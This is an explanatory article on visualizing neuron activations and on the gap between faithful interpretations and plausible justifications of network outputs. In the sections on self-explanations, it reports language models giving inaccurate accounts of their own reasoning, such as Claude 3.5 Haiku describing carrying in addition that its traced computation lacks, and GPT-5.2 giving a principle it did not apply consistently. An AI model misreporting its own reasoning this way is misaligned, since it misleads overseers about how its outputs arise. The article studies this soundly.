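# Visualizing neuron activations: how to see which units respond to an input, and why that does not justify the output

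## What an activation is and what a display of it shows

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word, through a long series of small arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those steps by adjusting them until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. For each input, the network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the output. Activation visualization displays these numbers, or inputs that make them large, so that a person can see which internal elements of the network respond to which inputs.

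The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) found that people visualize neural networks to understand a model's decisions, but also to debug models, choose between them and teach. They need some such aid because the networks are so large. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in much of the early work, has 60 million trained parameters, and nobody can tell from a list of them what the program does with a picture of a cat.

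### From a weighted sum to an activation

A neuron, the smallest element of a neural network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, and adds the products together with another constant, the bias. The total then goes through an activation function, and the result is the neuron's activation. According to Runestone Academy's online textbook, the default function in many deep networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

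Take a neuron with three inputs, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. On the input (1, 0, 1) the total is

2·1 + (−1)·0 + 0.5·1 − 1 = 1.5,

and ReLU leaves it alone, so the activation is 1.5. On the input (0, 1, 1) the total is

2·0 + (−1)·1 + 0.5·1 − 1 = −1.5,

and ReLU turns it into 0. The weights show why. A large first number pushes this neuron's activation up, a large second number pushes it down, the third has a small effect, and the bias sets a threshold that the rest has to clear. An activation of 0 also hides how far below the threshold the total fell: the input (0, 0, 1) gives a total of only −0.5, and ReLU turns that into 0 as well.

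In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) use "activation" for the total before the activation function is applied, so by their definition the value on (0, 1, 1) would be −1.5 instead of 0. Anyone comparing two displays needs to know whether each one plots the value before or after that function.

A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, usually on the same inputs but with different weights. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. They change with every input to the network, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

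### Neurons, channels and activation maps

A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so it needs fewer weights than a network that gives each neuron a separate weight for every pixel. The neuron above can serve as a filter for a row of numbers. As it slides along the row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, it covers (1, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 0). The activations are 1.5, 0 and 0 (on the last window the total is exactly zero). These three numbers, in order, form an activation map, which shows where along the row the filter responded and how strongly. On a photograph, the filter moves in two directions and the activation map is a grid. A filter and its responses at all positions make up a channel.

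Real layers have many channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines an eight-layer network that takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels. Their outputs go through ReLU, then a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood, then a rescaling. The result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 cells, or about 290,000 numbers.

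*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Distill, 2018) describes such a layer as a block of numbers whose width and height correspond to positions in the image and whose depth corresponds to channels. Each cell is one neuron's activation. A column through the depth holds all the layer's activations at one position, and a flat slice is the activation map of one channel. Because the slice keeps the layout of the image, a bright cell at the upper left means that the channel responded to something at the upper left of the photograph. The last layers of many image classifiers are fully connected and have no such layout. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is irrelevant, so a plot of them carries no spatial information.

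The literature uses its terms loosely. For example, the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. "Unit" is the most convenient general word for any internal element whose response someone displays, whether a neuron, a channel or a sparse feature. A sparse feature is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons (a "direction" in its activations) that a second trained model identifies and that is active on only a few inputs. Researchers turned to such combinations partly because single neurons can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier Distill article, shows a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Units like this are hard to label, that is, to describe in a few words such as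 "floppy ear".

The same ideas apply to language models, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). A layer applies the same weights at every token, much as a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so a unit's activation map is a row of numbers, one per token. The usual display colors the background of each token by the size of the activation. A textbook chapter, also titled *Feature Visualization*, mentions neurons in a text network that fired at the ends of lines and others that fired inside web addresses, patterns that are easy to spot in colored text. A strongly colored token marks where the unit responded, but the word that caused the response may be several tokens earlier, because language models carry information forward from earlier tokens.

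### Three displays that people confuse

Papers on this subject tend to put several easily confused kinds of picture side by side. The kinds differ in what the person making the picture holds fixed and what she searches over.

A display of the activations on one input, such as a photograph or sentence, shows which units responded, how strongly, and (for channels and tokens) where. For the toy neuron and the input (1, 0, 1), the whole display is the number 1.5.

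To collect top examples, one instead holds the unit fixed, runs a whole dataset through the network and keeps the inputs with the highest activations. If the dataset for the toy neuron is the eight possible combinations of zeros and ones, only three give a positive activation and become its top examples: (1, 0, 1) with 1.5, (1, 0, 0) with 1, and (1, 1, 1) with 0.5. A person then has to guess what they have in common. The guess is harder with photographs. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response.

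Feature visualization also holds the unit fixed but doesn't use the dataset. A program starts from an arbitrary input, often random noise, and changes it step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. The aim is to synthesize the input that would activate the unit most, whether or not anything like it occurs in the world. The input's size has to be limited, or its numbers could grow forever. Erhan and colleagues fixed the input's overall length, and they note that for a neuron in the first layer the best input is then proportional to the weights. For the toy neuron, the best input of the same length as (1, 0, 1) is roughly (1.23, −0.62, 0.31), with an activation of about 2.24. No input in the dataset of zeros and ones produces as high an activation. The synthesized input also shows that raising the second number lowers the activation, which a person looking at the top examples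 could only infer. But it contains a negative number, which no input in the dataset does. The same trade-off appears in large networks, where the synthesized image can isolate what activates the unit but look unlike any photograph the network will ever process.

These displays can give different impressions of the same unit. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, the nine top examples for one channel in the fifth convolutional layer suggested that it detected dog faces. When they displayed its activations on a new picture, the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Their synthesized images contained some trace of the flowers, but the top examples had none, so anyone who looked only at the top examples would have concluded that the channel detected only dogs.

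### Saliency maps are something else

A saliency map is a heat map over the input that marks the parts said to matter for an output or a unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a simple version for deep image classifiers, which compute a score for each class, such as "dog". The method takes the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and plots the absolute value. In a color image, each pixel has three such values, one per color channel, and the map shows the largest. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

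For the toy neuron at the input (1, 0, 1), the method gives (2, 1, 0.5), the absolute values of the three weights. None of these numbers is an activation. The second position has a saliency of 1 even though its input is 0, because changing that input slightly would still affect the result.

An activation map and a saliency map can look alike, since both are often drawn as patches of color over a photograph. The activation map shows how strongly one unit responded at each place, while the saliency map estimates how much a result depends on each place. The two can highlight different parts of the same picture. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded, for each position, the response of the strongest channel in the fifth layer and the network's probability for the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the car, but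 the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. A large activation is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on the unit. Testing for that dependence requires intervening on the unit, for instance by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero or another fixed value and checking how the output changes.

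*Feature Visualization* warns that some earlier papers used the term "feature visualization" for what most people now call saliency maps or attribution.

### A short history

Early pictures of neural networks mostly showed the first layer, whose weights a person can view directly as small images. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues synthesized inputs for units in the second and third layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They started from nine different random inputs per unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvolutional" network, which runs a layer's operations in reverse, to project a single activation back onto the pixels that produced it. Their pictures revealed flaws in AlexNet's early layers, and they improved its accuracy by using smaller, more closely spaced filters. Simonyan and colleagues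 soon showed that this projection is nearly the same calculation as the derivative behind their saliency maps, differing only in how it treats ReLU. In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program that shows activations changing live in response to webcam video. In 2018 Hohman and colleagues found that most of this work still concerned images. Researchers have since applied these displays to language models, often with sparse features in place of neurons. The 2009 technique is still in use, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it almost unchanged, for neurons and for channels.

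### Interpretation, justification, faithfulness, plausibility

Four more terms describe what people hope to get from a display. An interpretation is an account of how the network arrived at its output; some authors call it introspection. A justification is an account of why the output is right or acceptable, whether or not the network used those reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) draws on a similar contrast from philosophy between "why" questions and "why-should" questions. Faithfulness is how closely an account matches what the network does, and plausibility is how well it convinces a person.

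Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "boat" because of the water around the boat. "It responded to the water" is then a faithful interpretation, though perhaps a disappointing one. "The object has a hull and a sail" justifies the label, and most people would find it more plausible, but it is false as an account of how the network reached the label.

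## Choosing the question: how the network decided, or why the decision is right

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "western grebe", a black-and-white water bird, and someone asks why. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives two possible answers: "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" and "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". It calls the first an introspection explanation, its term for an interpretation, and the second a justification explanation.

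Both answers may be true at once. Perhaps filter 2 responds to red eyes and the classifier uses it to recognize grebes. To connect the filter to the eyes, a person has to show that filter 2 responds to red eyes and not to any small red spot. She also has to show, for instance by ablation, that the grebe score depends on filter 2. Finally, she has to know that western grebes have red eyes, which is a fact about birds that she can find in a field guide but not in a display of activations.

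It therefore helps to decide, before recording any activations, whether the question is about the network or about the bird. This is harder because authors use the same words in different ways. *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is a good one, which may or may not describe how the system made it. Hendricks and colleagues use the word the same way. But *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses "explanation" for the mechanism behind an output and "interpretation" for what the output means to the person who has to act on it. In its example of a car's check-engine light, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that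 the driver should see a mechanic. Broniatowski's "explanation" is thus close to what other authors call interpretation or introspection.

### How a network learned to write justifications

Hendricks and colleagues wanted their system to produce the sentence about red eyes. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. For an earlier project, people had written five sentences about each photograph, describing the birds' beaks, feathers and markings. The writers had not been asked why a bird belonged to its species or how a network might recognize it.

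The system first uses an image classifier, which is right about 84% of the time on this collection, to predict the species. A second network then generates a sentence word by word, using the words so far, the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from the classifier's next-to-last layer. The system puts the species name and "because" in front of this sentence, so the "because" is part of a template and doesn't reflect any finding about causes.

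During training, the sentence generator adjusts its weights to make this quantity as large as possible (leaving out the averaging over examples):

log p(w | I, C) + λ · E[p(C | w̃)]

Here I is the photograph, C is the bird's species, w is a person's sentence about the photograph, and w̃ is a sentence from the generator. The expression log p(w | I, C) grows as the generator gets better at predicting the human sentence. The expression E[p(C | w̃)] is the average reward for being specific, where the reward is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct species given only the generated sentence. "This is a white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species. The constant λ sets how much the reward counts. Because choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful derivative, Hendricks and colleagues used a reinforcement learning technique that samples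 whole sentences and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

The sentence classifier was not very good. It named the right species for 22% of the human sentences it had not seen in training, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. It reached 59% on sentences from the fully trained generator. The reward made the sentences more specific.

But the formula doesn't depend on what the image classifier relied on. If the classifier recognized grebes by the water around them, the human sentences would still be about beaks and eyes, the sentence classifier would still reward "red eye", and training would still push the generator toward those words. The generator does receive the classifier's internal numbers, which may contain information about the classifier's evidence, but training never rewards it for passing that information on.

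In a small test, Hendricks and colleagues gave the generator photographs with false labels. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow labeled "painted bunting", a very colorful species, it produced a sentence about a red belly and a blue head, which the swallow did not have. Given an orange-and-black oriole with the same false label, it produced a sentence about red and yellow, which are closer to the oriole's real colors. The sentences therefore depend on both the photograph and the label, and a wrong label can introduce false evidence.

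Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Random ordering would give an average rank of 3. The full version did best, at 2.78. The second best, at 2.92, ignored the photograph and produced one fixed sentence per species. Even as justifications, the full version's sentences were therefore only slightly better than a fixed description of each species.

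This is consistent with what Hendricks and colleagues set out to do. They chose justifications because people who know little about computer vision may find them more useful, and they hoped that later systems would also begin to explain the internal mechanism.

### An attempt to supply both

Several members of the same group soon tried to put an interpretation next to the justification. The system in *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) answers questions about photographs, writes a sentence in support of each answer, and draws two heat maps. The maps come from attention mechanisms, which are parts of the network that assign a weight to each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the picture. If a(n, m) is the raw score the network computes for the cell in row n and column m, the weight is

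α(n, m) = exp(a(n, m)) / Σ exp(a(i, j)),

where the sum runs over all the cells. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies the activations in each cell by the cell's weight, adds the results together and computes its answer from the total. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, which is why Park and colleagues regard the map as introspective. The system computes one set of weights on the way to the answer. Once it has the answer, it computes another set on the way to the supporting sentence.

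In one example, the question is "What is the person doing?" and the system correctly answers "Skiing". The map for the answer concentrates on the skis and the person's legs. The map for the written justification highlights other evidence, such as the hill, which then appears in the justification. Park and colleagues conclude that their model need not attend to the same evidence when answering and when justifying the answer.

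This improves on the bird system because a user can compare the maps and see the discrepancy. But the map for the answer is limited as an interpretation, because it shows where the activations came from but not what they represented, and each cell in such a deep layer combines information from a wide area of the photograph. Park and colleagues evaluated their maps against regions that people had marked as the best evidence for the answer. A map can score well on that comparison by matching human expectations, even if the network relied on something else.

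A later version of the work, *Multimodal Explanations*, moves further toward justification. Park, Hendricks and colleagues describe the systems they train as justification systems, and they concede that justifications would not necessarily help an engineer debug a component. They argue that working out why someone would call a picture "a calico cat" is a basic problem for AI in its own right, alongside recognizing the cat. To train their system, they collected about 42,000 written explanations of answers to questions about photographs and 54,000 of how people could tell what someone in a picture was doing. They suggest that researchers could also use this data to see how well interpretations agree with human justifications. Such agreement would be interesting, but it would not show that the interpretations were faithful.

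### Faithful or not, justifying or not

An account can be faithful without justifying the output, justify the output without being faithful, do both, or do neither. A made-up example with two classifiers illustrates all four cases. Both correctly label a photograph of a wolf standing in snow as "wolf". The "animal classifier" relies on the wolf's long legs and yellow eyes. The "snow classifier" relies on the snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

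| | Account: "It has long legs and yellow eyes" | Account: "There is snow on the ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal classifier | Faithful and justifies the label | Neither faithful nor a justification |
| Snow classifier | Justifies the label but is not faithful | Faithful but does not justify the label |

The account about legs and eyes describes the wolf, so it supports the label equally well for both classifiers. Its faithfulness depends on which classifier produced the label, and a reader can't determine that by looking at the wolf.

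The snow classifier gets the right answer from an irrelevant background. A person who sees only the photograph, the label and the sentence about legs and eyes has no reason to suspect this. But relying on the background can produce wrong labels for other photographs. Broniatowski reproduces a case in which a classifier labeled a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it. That output has a faithful interpretation (the snow) but no successful justification, because the label is wrong. It could still have a plausible justification, since huskies look a lot like wolves. A sentence about pointed ears and thick grey fur could be true of the dog and convince a casual reader.

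An account that is neither faithful nor a justification can still mislead. If a heat map marks the snow when the network relied on the animal, an engineer may spend weeks collecting photographs of wolves on grass to fix a problem the network doesn't have. Some saliency methods are prone to this kind of error.

### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

A user can ask a language model how it got an answer, and it will produce a fluent reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared one such reply with what they could trace inside the model.

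"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a second model, made of sparse features, to stand in for parts of the original, then traced how the features influenced one another. They found two groups of features working in parallel. One group represented the approximate size of the sum, around 92. The other handled the last digits, and included a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. This feature raised the probability of answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

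When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. These steps justify the answer, because anyone can check them and they prove that 95 is right. But if the researchers traced the computation correctly, the description is false as an interpretation, because the procedure they found has no carrying step.

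The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to do arithmetic by whatever internal means produced correct answers. Similarly, the bird system's sentences came from human descriptions of birds, while its labels came from a classifier that had learned separately to tell species apart. The evidence about the addition is not conclusive, because the sparse features only approximate the original model, but unlike the model's written reply, it comes from inside the network.

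### Self-explanations that predict behavior

Self-explanations can still be useful, despite the addition example. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. For example, a model receives a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar patient from the same dataset, one who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Another language model, the predictor, guesses the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

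The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise the accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

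Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models current around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model had a positive gain when averaged over five predictors, from 11% to about 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after receiving them. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

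To check whether any sensible explanation would have done as well, the researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were slightly more useful in every family. The difference was largest of the five families for the GPT-5 models, where the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models. So around nine-tenths of the gain came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied without access to the model being explained. The remaining tenth is the best evidence in the study that self-explanations carry information about the model itself.

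These results are compatible with the addition example, because the studies apply different standards. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs. The Anthropic researchers compared the explanation with the internal computation. Someone who believed the model carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, and would go wrong only where the two procedures lead to different mistakes. An explanation can therefore predict behavior well even if it misdescribes the mechanism, and only the mechanism matters for deciding which units to look at.

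Even the standard of prediction has limits. The main results concern yes-or-no judgments about people described by a few attributes, and the gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues note that the score is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single bad explanation could do serious harm. They also leave open what would happen if a model had an incentive to misreport its reasons.

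### What the clinicians rated

Another way to compare kinds of account is to ask experts which ones they find helpful, as Spinks and Moens (2019) did with chest X-rays in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*. Their system converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, then decodes the list into a diagnosis followed by a supporting caption, such as "heart size slightly elevated". It also generates an artificial X-ray showing how the image might have looked under the nearest alternative diagnosis. The only two possible diagnoses were "normal" and "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

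For comparison, Spinks and Moens trained a more conventional classifier with similar accuracy and drew heat maps from it. They call these saliency maps but computed them from activations in a middle layer and a later layer, so the maps are closer to activation maps than to the derivative-based saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

Three trained clinicians assessed the results on 300 X-rays, half with heat maps and half with justifications (captions and artificial X-rays). For the main question, they rated how much the evidence helped explain why the system had proposed the diagnosis, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). The heat maps received a mean rating of 1.31 and the justifications 2.39, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

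These ratings measure plausibility. A clinician can judge whether a slightly enlarged heart supports a diagnosis of cardiomegaly, but she can't tell whether the network relied on the heart's size, and Spinks and Moens did not test either kind of account against the network's computation. The same limit applies when raters were asked whether the network seemed to understand which parts of the X-ray mattered, a question on which the heat maps scored 1.81 and the justifications 2.45. Spinks and Moens suspect that the justifications scored higher on this question partly because they were better justifications. A network that detected enlarged hearts from some irrelevant mark on the film could have received the same ratings, as long as its captions were about hearts.

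The two means are also less directly comparable than they look, because the heat maps and the captions came from different networks and accompanied different X-rays. The clinicians therefore did not see two accounts of the same decision. Most of the X-rays in the collection were normal, and it is hard to know what a heat map could usefully mark on a healthy chest. The justifications' mean of 2.39 is itself just below the middle of the scale. The clinicians' own judgments were almost identical under the two methods. They agreed with 89% of the diagnoses that came with heat maps and 88% of those with justifications, and their certainty about their own final diagnosis was 3.75 out of 4 for both.

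The study does show that these clinicians learned very little from a heat map on its own. That is a problem for anyone who plans to show activation displays to doctors, even if the displays are perfectly faithful.

### Does anyone need the mechanism?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is often a means to another end, such as justifying decisions, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. If so, people who demand to see inside a network should explain why.

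Some ethicists go further and hold that justifications serve most of these ends better than any view of the mechanism could. They argue, in part, that trained systems tend to rely on proxies, which merely correlate with whatever makes a decision right, so a list of those proxies does not tell the person affected whether the decision is right. For example, a hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 used patients' expected medical costs as a proxy for their medical need, but Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same expected costs. Deciding whether cost was a fair measure of need required a comparison with the patients' health and a view about what the hospital ought to measure, which even exact knowledge of how the algorithm calculated costs would not have provided.

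Another argument compares machines with people. To check whether a loan officer treats applicants equally, an auditor examines the reasons she gives and whether she applies them consistently, not what happens inside her head. If she uses an algorithm's justification to make up her own mind, the argument goes, her reasons are the ones that count, and it matters little how the algorithm arrived at its suggestion.

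One worry is that a system built to produce justifications will also produce them for its mistakes. Defenders of this view reply that a justification for a wrong decision has to contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert has a chance of spotting. This reply is convincing when the reader can check every step, as with 36 + 59, but less so for the snow classifier. When that classifier labels a wolf in the snow, the label is correct and the sentence about legs and eyes is true, so an expert has no mistake to find. A justification concerns only one output, but the mechanism also affects how the network will label new photographs, and here it will make the network label huskies in snow as wolves.

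An auditor could discover this without looking inside the network, by testing it on huskies in snow, but she would have to think of snow first. The best reason to use an interpretation to find errors is that it can suggest which tests to run. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of AlexNet's early layers helped in this way. Well-written justifications for AlexNet's labels would not have revealed its flaws. Park and colleagues concede essentially the same point about debugging.

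*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) treats explanation and justification as complementary. On this view, an explanation reports how a decision came about and succeeds if the recipient understands it, while a justification gives reasons for the decision and succeeds if the recipient can accept it as legitimate, even when it goes against her. One often leads to the other. A bank that tells an applicant "your income is below the threshold" has explained its refusal. If she then asks why the threshold is set at that level, she is asking for a justification, and the bank has to discuss its lending policy and the risk of unaffordable debt.

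Tajouri and colleagues' main case is university admission in France, where the national platform Parcoursup matches applicants to courses using a published procedure, the Gale-Shapley algorithm. The education ministry can explain how the matching works and show that it complies with the law. This does not satisfy rejected applicants, they say, who want to know why a good student did not get a place on the course of her choice. Universities apply their own criteria, some by hand and some with their own algorithms, and applicants often receive only standardized replies. So a correct, public explanation of an algorithm can still fail to justify its result for a particular person.

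A justification can also sound respectable without being the real reason for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues describe an imaginary company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighborhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Some applicants may accept this reason, but it can hide an intention to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. An auditor who compared the company's stated reason with its decisions would find them consistent. To uncover the real reason, she would need evidence about how and why the company built the filter. For a trained network, this includes evidence about what the network responds to.

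Legislators have not settled on one kind of account either. As Tajouri and colleagues read it, the European Union's data protection regulation requires "meaningful information" about the logic of fully automated decisions but contains no explicit duty to justify them, and the EU's AI Act never defines what an explanation is. American credit law is more specific. Broniatowski quotes a rule that lenders who turn down an application must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", which means the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. If a lender's system rejected an applicant because of her address, the lender cannot comply by citing her income, even if her income would have justified the rejection.

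## Recording and displaying the activations of one input

To find out how a network reached an output, a person can begin with the activations it computed on the way there. Recording them takes a few lines of code and no guesswork, because the program only copies numbers that the network computes anyway. Drawing them is harder, because each decision about which ones to draw, and how brightly, changes what people notice. The procedure is as follows:

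1. Choose a layer. Storing every layer costs time and disk space, and Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ActiVis*, learned from engineers at Facebook that usually only a few layers of a model interest them, such as the last one before the output.
2. Prepare the input the way the network's training did, and run it through the network. Many image classifiers, for example, expect the difference between a photograph and the average training photograph. Given the raw photograph, they compute activations for an input unlike any they trained on.
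3. Copy the layer's activations to storage, and note whether they come from before or after the activation function.
4. Choose a scale, meaning a rule that turns each number into a shade.
5. Draw the shades in the layout of the layer, which is a grid for a channel and a row for a text.

### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

The Deep Visualization Toolbox of Yosinski and colleagues performs these steps continuously on webcam video. Its network, a close copy of AlexNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures.

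The fifth convolutional layer of this network has 256 channels, each with an activation map of 13 by 13 cells, so every frame of video produces 43,264 activations in that layer. The program draws each map as a grayscale picture and tiles the 256 pictures in a 16-by-16 grid. Each tile keeps the layout of the frame, but the order of the tiles is arbitrary, so neighboring tiles need not have anything in common. When the user selects a tile, the program enlarges it and shows the channel's top examples and some synthesized images next to it.

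The network has a single path from input to output, so, as Yosinski and colleagues point out, all the information it uses has to pass through every layer. If a hat in the photograph left no trace in any of the 256 tiles, it could not affect the label. In networks with branches or shortcuts, however, information can bypass the displayed layer.

One of the tiles, channel 151, lit up wherever a face appeared. It responded to people in front of the webcam, to a cat and to lions in a photograph, and it kept responding when the size, pose or lighting of the face changed. Although none of the 1,000 classes is "face", Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they provide useful partial information for telling the classes apart. The channel's nine top examples are all human faces, so they give too narrow an impression of what it responds to, as do the top examples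 of the channel for dogs and flowers.

This evidence is informal because a user moves around, watches the tile and forms an opinion without counting how often the channel misses a face or responds to something else. It also does not show whether channel 151 contributed to the network's two most probable classes for the picture with the cat, "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard".

The webcam also showed that the class probabilities changed a lot from moment to moment, often because of camera noise alone. Yosinski and colleagues had expected low, steady probabilities, because a typical view of a person contains none of the 1,000 classes. The two fully connected layers before the output also flickered, while the fifth convolutional layer kept detecting faces, shoulders and text. A snapshot of a late layer may therefore show a pattern that would be gone in the next frame. A simple precaution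 is to record several nearly identical inputs, such as copies of one photograph with a little noise added, and to ignore any pattern that doesn't persist across them.

### How the scale changes the picture

Suppose one channel responds to faces and another to printed text, and the photograph contains a face but no text. The table gives both channels' activations at four positions, followed by the shades that three scales produce, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

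| | Face channel | Text channel |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0, 2, 10, 4 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Shades if each channel is divided by its own maximum in this photograph | 0, 0.2, 1, 0.4 | 0, 0.2, 1, 0.4 |
| Shades if both are divided by the larger maximum, 10 | 0, 0.2, 1, 0.4 | 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Shades if each is divided by its maximum over a large dataset, say 20 for faces and 10 for text | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 |

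When each channel has its own scale, the two tiles look identical. A person would conclude that there is text at the third position, although the text channel's response there is a twentieth of the face channel's and a twentieth of the highest value the text channel can reach. In a grid of 256 tiles, this scaling gives a white cell to every channel that responds at all, so the layer looks highly active even on a photograph of a blank wall.

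A shared scale solves this problem but hides strong responses in channels that never produce large numbers. If the text channel had never exceeded 0.6 on any photograph, for example, 0.5 would be a very strong response but could look dim. Dividing each channel's activations by their maximum over a dataset avoids both problems, but requires running the network on the dataset first. On any scale, brightness doesn't measure importance, because a small activation with a large weight in the next layer can matter more than a large activation with a small weight.

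Some programs also subtract each channel's minimum before dividing. Activations of 9.8, 9.9, 10 and 9.8 then become shades of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, so a nearly uniform response looks sharply localized.

Clipping replaces every value above a ceiling with the ceiling. With a ceiling of 4, the face channel's 10 and 4 both turn white, so the viewer can't tell the peak from its neighbor. Clipping is still sometimes necessary, because language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, in a handful of neurons and at particular tokens. On an unclipped shared scale, these turn everything else black. One scale for a whole model is also rarely useful, because activations differ in size from layer to layer, in some cases by several orders of magnitude (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

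People who want one number per channel instead of a grid often average over positions. In a 13 by 13 map, a channel with one activation of 10 and 168 zeros averages about 0.06, so it ranks below a channel with 0.1 in every cell. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses the maximum instead, because averaging may dampen the channels that matter. However, the maximum can be the same for an image of one face as for an image of a crowd.

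Another common shortcut is to list only a layer's ten or twenty strongest units. The list has the same length whether one unit stands out or two hundred are nearly tied. It also favors units that respond strongly to every input. A channel that reaches 10 on every photograph will be at the top of the list for the photograph being examined, even though its activation carries no information about that photograph. Recognizing such a unit requires looking at its activations on other inputs.

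### Comparing many inputs at once

Kahng and colleagues designed ActiVis to compare activations across inputs, in sessions with more than 15 engineers and researchers at Facebook. They observe that 100 activations from one input mean little, but that patterns emerge when several inputs appear together. ActiVis draws a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each input, and uses darker circles for stronger activations. A row can also show the average activations of a group of inputs, such as all the questions in a dataset that contain the word "where". Sorting the columns by one group's averages puts the neurons that respond most to that group side by side. Another panel shows each input as a dot and uses t-SNE to place inputs with similar activations close together.

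Computing the average activations for each group takes about as long as testing the model on the same data. Let A be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let S be a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each group, containing a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The product SᵀA contains the total activation of each neuron in each group, and dividing each row by the size of its group gives the averages.

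Kahng and colleagues illustrate ActiVis with a hypothetical user whose network sorts questions into six categories. The network misclassifies many questions about numbers as requests for a description, and these questions often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the questions that begin this way, sees no pattern in the group's row of activations, and suspects that the network has not learned to distinguish the questions' purposes.

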